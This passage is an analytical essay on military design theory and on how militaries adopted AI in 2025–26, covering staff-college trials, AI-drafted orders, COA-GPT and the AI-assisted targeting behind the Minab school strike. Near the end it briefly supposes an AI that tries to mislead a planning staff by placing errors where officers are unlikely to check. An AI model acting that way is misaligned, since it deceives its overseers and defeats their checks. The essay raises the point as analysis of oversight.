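The Israeli army founded its Operational Theory Research Institute in 1994, and Naveh became its leading figure. He and his colleagues drew on systems theory, Soviet military thought, architecture and French postmodern philosophy. Their favourite success came in April 2002, when paratroopers under Colonel Aviv Kochavi avoided the streets of Nablus and fought through the city by blowing holes in the walls between buildings. In OTH Journal's *Changing Change While It Changes* (2018), Zweibelson credits design with helping the paratroopers rethink the city, and notes that their casualties were very low.

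Przybyło replies that soldiers had done the same at Stalingrad, Ortona and Aachen, and that Kochavi could have saved time by visiting a library. Zweibelson agrees that the technique was old but says the achievement was questioning the army's procedures. Both may be right, but the Israelis also had far better weapons and intelligence than their opponents, and nobody can say what a commander without Naveh's vocabulary would have done.

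The Lebanon war of July 2006 did lasting damage to the method's reputation. Three months earlier, Israel's chief of staff, Dan Halutz, had signed a new doctrine that mixed Naveh's ideas with a belief in precision air power. Commanders ordered units to "render the enemy incoherent" or to make the enemy feel "chased down", and many officers could not tell what they were supposed to do. Naveh had said that his method was "not intended for ordinary mortals". In *A Case Against Systemic Operational Design* (2009), Milan Vego, a professor at the US Naval War College, called the method a major cause of Israel's failure, but he also blamed an overreliance on air power and technology.

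Defenders blame the leadership that took over from the method's supporters. Vego reports that Huba Wass de Czege, a retired American general, claimed the Israeli army had rejected SOD early in 2006, shelved the plans based on it and retired its advocates. But Vego quotes Naveh himself as saying that SOD was the core of the new doctrine. Naveh also said that Halutz had not understood it.

Przybyło sides with the critics but reports a fact that helps the defence. The institute mainly influenced Central Command, which covers the West Bank, and officers who had taken its courses. It had no effect on the other two regional commands, including Northern Command, which fought the war in Lebanon. An army could hardly have absorbed a difficult way of thinking in three months, so the war probably tested the vocabulary more than the method. The vocabulary failed badly, which matters because a staff has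 to turn any design into orders that tired people can follow.

Israel's State Comptroller also found that the institute had issued no publication on its own doctrine between 1993 and 2005. The institute's head explained that the knowledge was constantly changing.

Vego's more basic objection is that planning should start from the desired result and work backwards, whereas SOD starts from present conditions and looks for the next useful step. He adds that good planners have always reconsidered their objective when the situation changes drastically. Working backwards is sound advice when political leaders know what they want, but it helps less when the objective itself is wrong, which is the problem design is meant to address.

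### The American version

In 2005, students at the US Army's School of Advanced Military Studies tried SOD, with Naveh's help, on two Second World War campaigns, the Allied landings in North Africa and the recapture of the Philippines. According to Przybyło, they understood each problem more fully as a result and found that a small trained team could do the work. But the planners who received their designs struggled to use them. The students also thought that combining analytical and imaginative thinking was too difficult for most officers.

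The Army went ahead with a simpler version, issuing a pamphlet in 2008 and adding design to its main planning manual in 2010. NATO followed to some extent. Its planning doctrine told commanders to choose among a traditional, a systemic and a design approach, according to Erdeniz (2016) in *Approaches to Operational Art Revisited*. Among the sceptics, Nocks (2010) asked in *The Mumbo-Jumbo of Design* whether the Army was repeating the Air Force's experience with "effects-based operations", another planning concept whose advocates made grand claims.

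Zweibelson dislikes the Army's version for the opposite reason. He writes in OTH Journal that the Army kept the parts of SOD it liked, discarded the rest, and added design terms to the same linear planning as before. *Self Disruption*, an article defending Naveh, likens the imitations to cheap copies from an online shop.

Zweibelson's theory of military bureaucracy predicts such dilution. The dilution also makes design very hard to refute, because its advocates can disown any failure unless they say beforehand what counts as design. Supporters credit design for the success in Nablus, blame Halutz for the failure in Lebanon, and say that the American version was not true design. In *Blending Postmodernism with Military Design Methodologies*, Zweibelson concedes that postmodern military thinkers have no agreed method and disagree widely about practical use.

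### The evidence that design education works

The evidence for military design consists of the student trial, the fighting in Nablus and the testimony of people who teach or admire the method, including Zweibelson. The trial is the most useful because it found both a benefit and a drawback, but the students assessed their own work, on campaigns whose outcomes they already knew. None of this evidence compares officers trained in design with similar officers who had the usual schooling. The evidence against design is no better, since the failure in Lebanon had many causes and the commanders there barely knew the method. Vego was fair to say in 2009 that there was no empirical evidence of success outside Israel, but that did not show that design fails.

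Zweibelson complains that militaries dismiss ideas they cannot test immediately, preferably with numbers. The complaint is reasonable for research on the wars of 2050, but less so for a course he taught for years. A war college could test the course by training half of forty staffs in design, then giving all forty the same order with a flaw in its purpose. Outside judges could record how many staffs in each group noticed the flaw, how long they took, and whether a battalion could carry out each staff's plan. The order could concern an AI system whose makers have misdescribed what it does.

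## The case for gradual adoption, and how militaries used AI in 2025 and 2026

Good trials of military design are scarce, but American staffs have begun to try out AI in a classroom, during exercises, at a headquarters in Japan and in a war with Iran. Many of the officers who have written about it favour gradual adoption. They would let AI read, sort and draft while people make the decisions, and they would revise doctrine as they learn which tasks to give AI and which to leave to people. If they are right, what Zweibelson considers the institution's main fault is actually its main asset.

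### Why automation needs routine

Jon Lindsay, a scholar of military technology at Georgia Tech, makes the best theoretical case for this view in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. He treats machine learning as an easier way to make predictions, meaning that it fills in missing information from information already held. A program can predict rain, but it cannot decide whether the user should take an umbrella, because that depends on how much the user minds getting wet. A decision also needs good data and what economists call judgement, a ranking of the possible outcomes. Data and judgement become more valuable as prediction gets easier.

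Businesses can often supply them. Shared technical standards keep their data consistent, customers do much the same thing millions of times, and managers broadly agree on what counts as success. Wars are rare and unlike one another, the enemy lies, and people on the same side may disagree about the aim. Lindsay concludes that automation will work best in the most bureaucratic parts of military life, such as supply, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis. Doctrine helps because it breaks complicated operations into standard steps. For example, a battalion that reports its fuel in the same format every evening produces data a program can learn from.

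Lindsay's historical example is David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel on the Reagan administration's planned missile shield. Parnas argued in 1985 that nobody could test the shield's software under realistic conditions. He wrote that military software becomes reliable because programmers repair it in the field, as they did in Vietnam, where they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A missile war would last only 30 to 90 minutes, he argued, which would leave no time for such repairs.

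Much of this is close to Zweibelson's own view, since he also thinks war is unpredictable. But he thinks standard procedures stop officers from noticing what is new, while Lindsay thinks machines can help only because of those procedures. Both have a point. A staff that records a hostile town as an obstacle produces tidy data but describes the town poorly. Lindsay expects the opponents of automated armies to shift the fight to places where the machines have no training. He also expects more subversion inside societies, which resembles phantasmal war but does not require AGI.

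Lindsay dismissed AGI as science fiction in the first year or so of ChatGPT. Language models have since made one of his conditions less strict. They can draft an order for a battle unlike any in their training data, because they have learned from text of every kind. His other condition, human judgement, applies as long as people supply the goals.

### Doctrine as a check on the machine

Colonel Patrick Sullivan directs the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. His foreword to the institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026) states the practical case for gradual adoption: "Technology absent doctrine creates vulnerability." Sullivan does not argue the point, but two reasons support it. An officer can catch a mistake in a machine's order only by knowing what a correct order looks like, and officers learn that from doctrine. Doctrine also sets out who approves the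 order, so that someone is accountable for it.

Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, applies this to planning. His test case is COA-GPT, an experimental program from the US Army's research laboratory that turns a commander's instructions into courses of action within seconds and runs them in a simulation. It scores each plan by adding ten points for destroying an enemy force or taking key ground, subtracting ten for a friendly unit lost or driven back, and counting casualties on both sides. Gallitelli compares this with the body counts of the Vietnam War, which units inflated to please their superiors. A plan that bypassed the enemy might score worse than one that killed more people. COA-GPT also gives each unit a single order at the start and cannot change it, and it lost more friendly units in simulation than methods that kept adjusting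 their orders.

Gallitelli wants a version that estimates its own uncertainty and hands the decision to a person when the uncertainty passes a set threshold. Doctrine would define AI as a source of options and set out when commanders should question or reject them. Special teams would attack the software to find its weaknesses, staff colleges would teach officers how it works, and both sides in field exercises would plan with it. These would be substantial changes to organisation and schooling, but they do not answer Zweibelson's main complaint, because they improve how a staff carries out its mission without requiring it to question whether the mission makes sense.

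### The Marine staff college

The Marine Command and Staff College ran five planning exercises in 2024–25 and gave a small number of students a language-model tool in four of them. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), by a faculty member and a graduate, draws on student surveys and the vendor's usage data. Students used the tool most during mission analysis and less in later steps, although those who persisted reported better answers. They were keener on it when working outside their own fields, as an artillery officer was when the exercise gave him an unfamiliar job. Students often asked each other instead of using the tool.

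Chapa and Cantu do not say how many students took part or compare plans made with the tool to plans made without it. The students who persisted may have been better at using the tool from the start. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own specialities and so needed less help.

The students relied on the tool most in mission analysis, and on subjects where they were least able to spot an error, which is a little worrying. Robert Rose, writing in the Modern War Institute's journal, warns that a staff that lets AI shorten mission analysis will not build the understanding it needs to judge AI's later work.

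Chapa and Cantu's conclusion that the planning team itself must change sounds like Zweibelson's, but the changes they propose are prompt templates, training and checkpoints at which the team must bring in AI's output. The college had added an AI tool to an old procedure, and the students often worked without it. Checkpoints would make them use it, but the trial doesn't show that they were wrong to prefer their colleagues.

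### A draft order in thirty minutes

A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division went further, using software to draft an order during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Twelve hours into planning a defence, the lead planner put on a headset and talked through the operation at a map for 20 minutes, while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. One program transcribed the talk and another turned the transcript into an order in the correct doctrinal format. The staff had a first draft 30 minutes later.

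Three captains from the brigade's staff, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, described the trial for the Modern War Institute. They say the brigade produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each. AI also pulled tasks out of the division's order, helped keep timetables consistent when the plan changed, and suggested awkward questions, such as what would happen if the main attack broke through half an hour early. The staff did not ask it for courses of action, and it had no part in decisions reserved for the commander.

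The software made dangerous mistakes. It misnamed units, invented control measures that were not in the original order, and got travel times wrong by 30 to 60 minutes. The captains say the section chiefs caught these errors, though nobody can be sure they caught them all. The network was also unclassified, and no enemy was trying to jam it.

The captains say 23 hours is much faster than most brigades manage, but they give no figure for comparison. Rose, who has served at the Army's training centres, never saw a unit there use AI for the MDMP. He also cites an observer who found that ten brigades with AI software still relied on analogue tools, though Fort Polk is a counterexample. But Rose adds that German division commanders in the Second World War issued orders within two hours of receiving their own, and that General Patton's staff, about the size of a modern brigade's, regularly produced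 orders daily. Conditions were different then, but the comparison suggests that modern staffs are slow for reasons that faster drafting will not fix.

The brigade was doing the old procedure faster, as its officers openly intended. Whether that is a fault depends on how they used the time they saved. The captains say they used it to judge the plan. The questions they quote are meant to find weak points in the plan and do not challenge the mission, which is reasonable for a brigade that has to organise a defence.

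### Three roles in Japan

The headquarters of US Forces Japan used language models in real planning, mostly on classified networks. Denzel (2026), one of the planners, describes the work in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*. The command has to keep forces ready, manage an alliance and deal with policy and diplomacy, often at the same time. When the planners asked for a framework defining the command's missions, the models quickly produced one tidy version after another, but each favoured one of these roles and distorted the others.

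The models sped up the drafting but could not set priorities, because the commander had to decide which objective should suffer for the sake of another. Denzel worries that a plan that looks balanced and complete can hide the fact that nobody has made that choice. He writes that AI "supercharges linear planning doctrine".

Because each new framework took little effort to produce, the planners could compare where each one failed, and they concluded that no single framework would fit. They advised the commander to accept three roles, each with its own mission and priorities.

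This trial comes closest of the three to what Zweibelson asks for, because faster drafting helped a staff question how it had framed its problem. Denzel offers no measurements, and the planners might have reached the same view without AI. His schooling may also have contributed, since he is a graduate of the School of Advanced Military Studies, where students tried systemic operational design in 2005. Still, the case counts against the idea that a staff that uses AI to speed up its procedures will never question them.

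### Operation Epic Fury

American forces used AI in choosing targets during the war with Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. They used the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines video, radar, intercepted signals and older databases. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That was more than double the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign, which the United States called Operation Epic Fury, included 13,000 strikes in 38 days, according to Pentagon data.

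On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school next to a Revolutionary Guard facility in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and said there were grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, writes that the targeting data predated the school's opening a decade ago and that nobody checked it against the latest satellite images.

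AI's part in the strike is less certain. In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased internal Pentagon review, which found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. Erfan (2026) summarises these findings in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, though the headline names only AI as a cause. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

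The Pentagon opened an investigation into the strike in March and interviewed service members involved, but had not published the results by late October, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. As of September, the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) listed questions that legislators should still ask about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

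Arquilla, a defence analyst, blames the US Air Force's obsession with tempo. American forces hit about 500 targets a day in the opening weeks, which he calculates left just under three minutes to consider each. This assumes that officers considered targets one at a time. They can work in parallel and may have examined many targets before the war, so the real figure could be much longer. His other charge, that people tend to defer to the machine, does not depend on this calculation. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses before Congress raised a similar worry in September, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

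Outdated data can lead to deadly mistakes even without AI. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA chose the wrong building, partly because its maps were out of date. If the reports about Minab are right, the strike fits Lindsay's theory well. Targeting is bureaucratic enough for software to do much of it, but the software still depends on someone updating the files. The strike also fits Zweibelson's picture of an institution speeding up a familiar procedure. It does not bear on his larger claim, because nobody suggests that Maven had aims of its own.

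The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy called for adopting the most advanced models within 30 days of their release. It also set up a board that could waive testing, contracting and hiring rules not required by law. Kane and Chaudhry, who welcome much of this, say that the department's capacity to evaluate the models has not kept up. This was not gradual adoption as its advocates describe it, so they can argue that Minab does not count against their approach, much as advocates of design argue that Lebanon does not count against theirs.

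Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Zweibelson would recognise this kind of adaptation, in which part of the remedy for a fast procedure is another tool. Arquilla makes the more basic criticism that the air campaign failed strategically, as he thinks such campaigns usually do. If he is right, American planners had become very good at the wrong task, and even a perfect target list would not have made the campaign succeed.

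### What officers are debating

In 2023 Zweibelson claimed that there was no serious military debate about where AI might take war. He cannot have meant debates about practical matters, since he called those necessary in the same year. The autumn 2025 issue of the Journal of Advanced Military Studies, published by Marine Corps University Press, is a rough check on how far the debate has moved. It has nine articles on AI and disruptive technologies. Six deal with AI, drones or autonomous weapons, and the other three cover space, cyber deterrence and speculative weapons such as antimatter missiles.

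Only two of the six papers are mainly tactical: Gallitelli's and a navy chaplain's study of what autonomous weapons may do to the consciences of the troops who work with them. Two more deal with whole campaigns (drone swarms and planning by teams of AI agents) and two with strategy (great-power competition and proxy wars), so officers are debating more than equipment. Zweibelson raises the prospect of AI that exceeds human intelligence, but in his introduction to the issue he describes none of the six as being about a machine with purposes of its own.

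This is only one themed issue, and a debate in 2025 is not evidence that there was one in 2023. But writers elsewhere treat AGI much as Lindsay did. Rose, for example, mentions superintelligence mainly to warn the Army against gambling on a breakthrough "which may not come". Zweibelson's complaint still looks largely fair on this narrower point.

### Where the two sides part

Advocates of gradual adoption assume that AI will remain a tool. Lindsay's distinction between prediction and judgement depends on that assumption, and so do the precautions at Fort Polk. The section chiefs at Fort Polk caught accidental software errors in places where an experienced officer would look. An AI trying to mislead the staff would put its errors where officers were less likely to check. None of these cases involved such a system, so they cannot show whether Zweibelson is right that AI will acquire ends of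 its own.

The sides also disagree about whether small changes add up to institutional change. Advocates of gradual adoption differ on where to stop. For example, the captains at Fort Polk kept AI out of developing courses of action, which is what COA-GPT does.

In the Modern War Institute's journal, Captain Christine Hogestyn describes a howitzer crew that received its firing data before it had finished setting up the gun. She argues that when calculation is this fast, human approval becomes the slowest step. She would keep the final human approval but automate much of the sorting and checking before it, and she would let AI replace people in a task once it makes far fewer errors in training than they do. Each step is sensible, but enough of them would move people from in the loop to on the loop without any general having decided to make that change.

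Small changes can therefore transform an institution, though not necessarily in a direction anyone chose, and the process can take a long time. Lindsay compares the present stage of AI with the early use of electricity, when factories had replaced their steam engines with electric motors but had not yet reorganised around the assembly line. Most of the staffs described here are at that stage, producing the same orders and target lists more quickly. Factories took decades to reorganise, and armed forces have that long only if AGI comes late or not at all.
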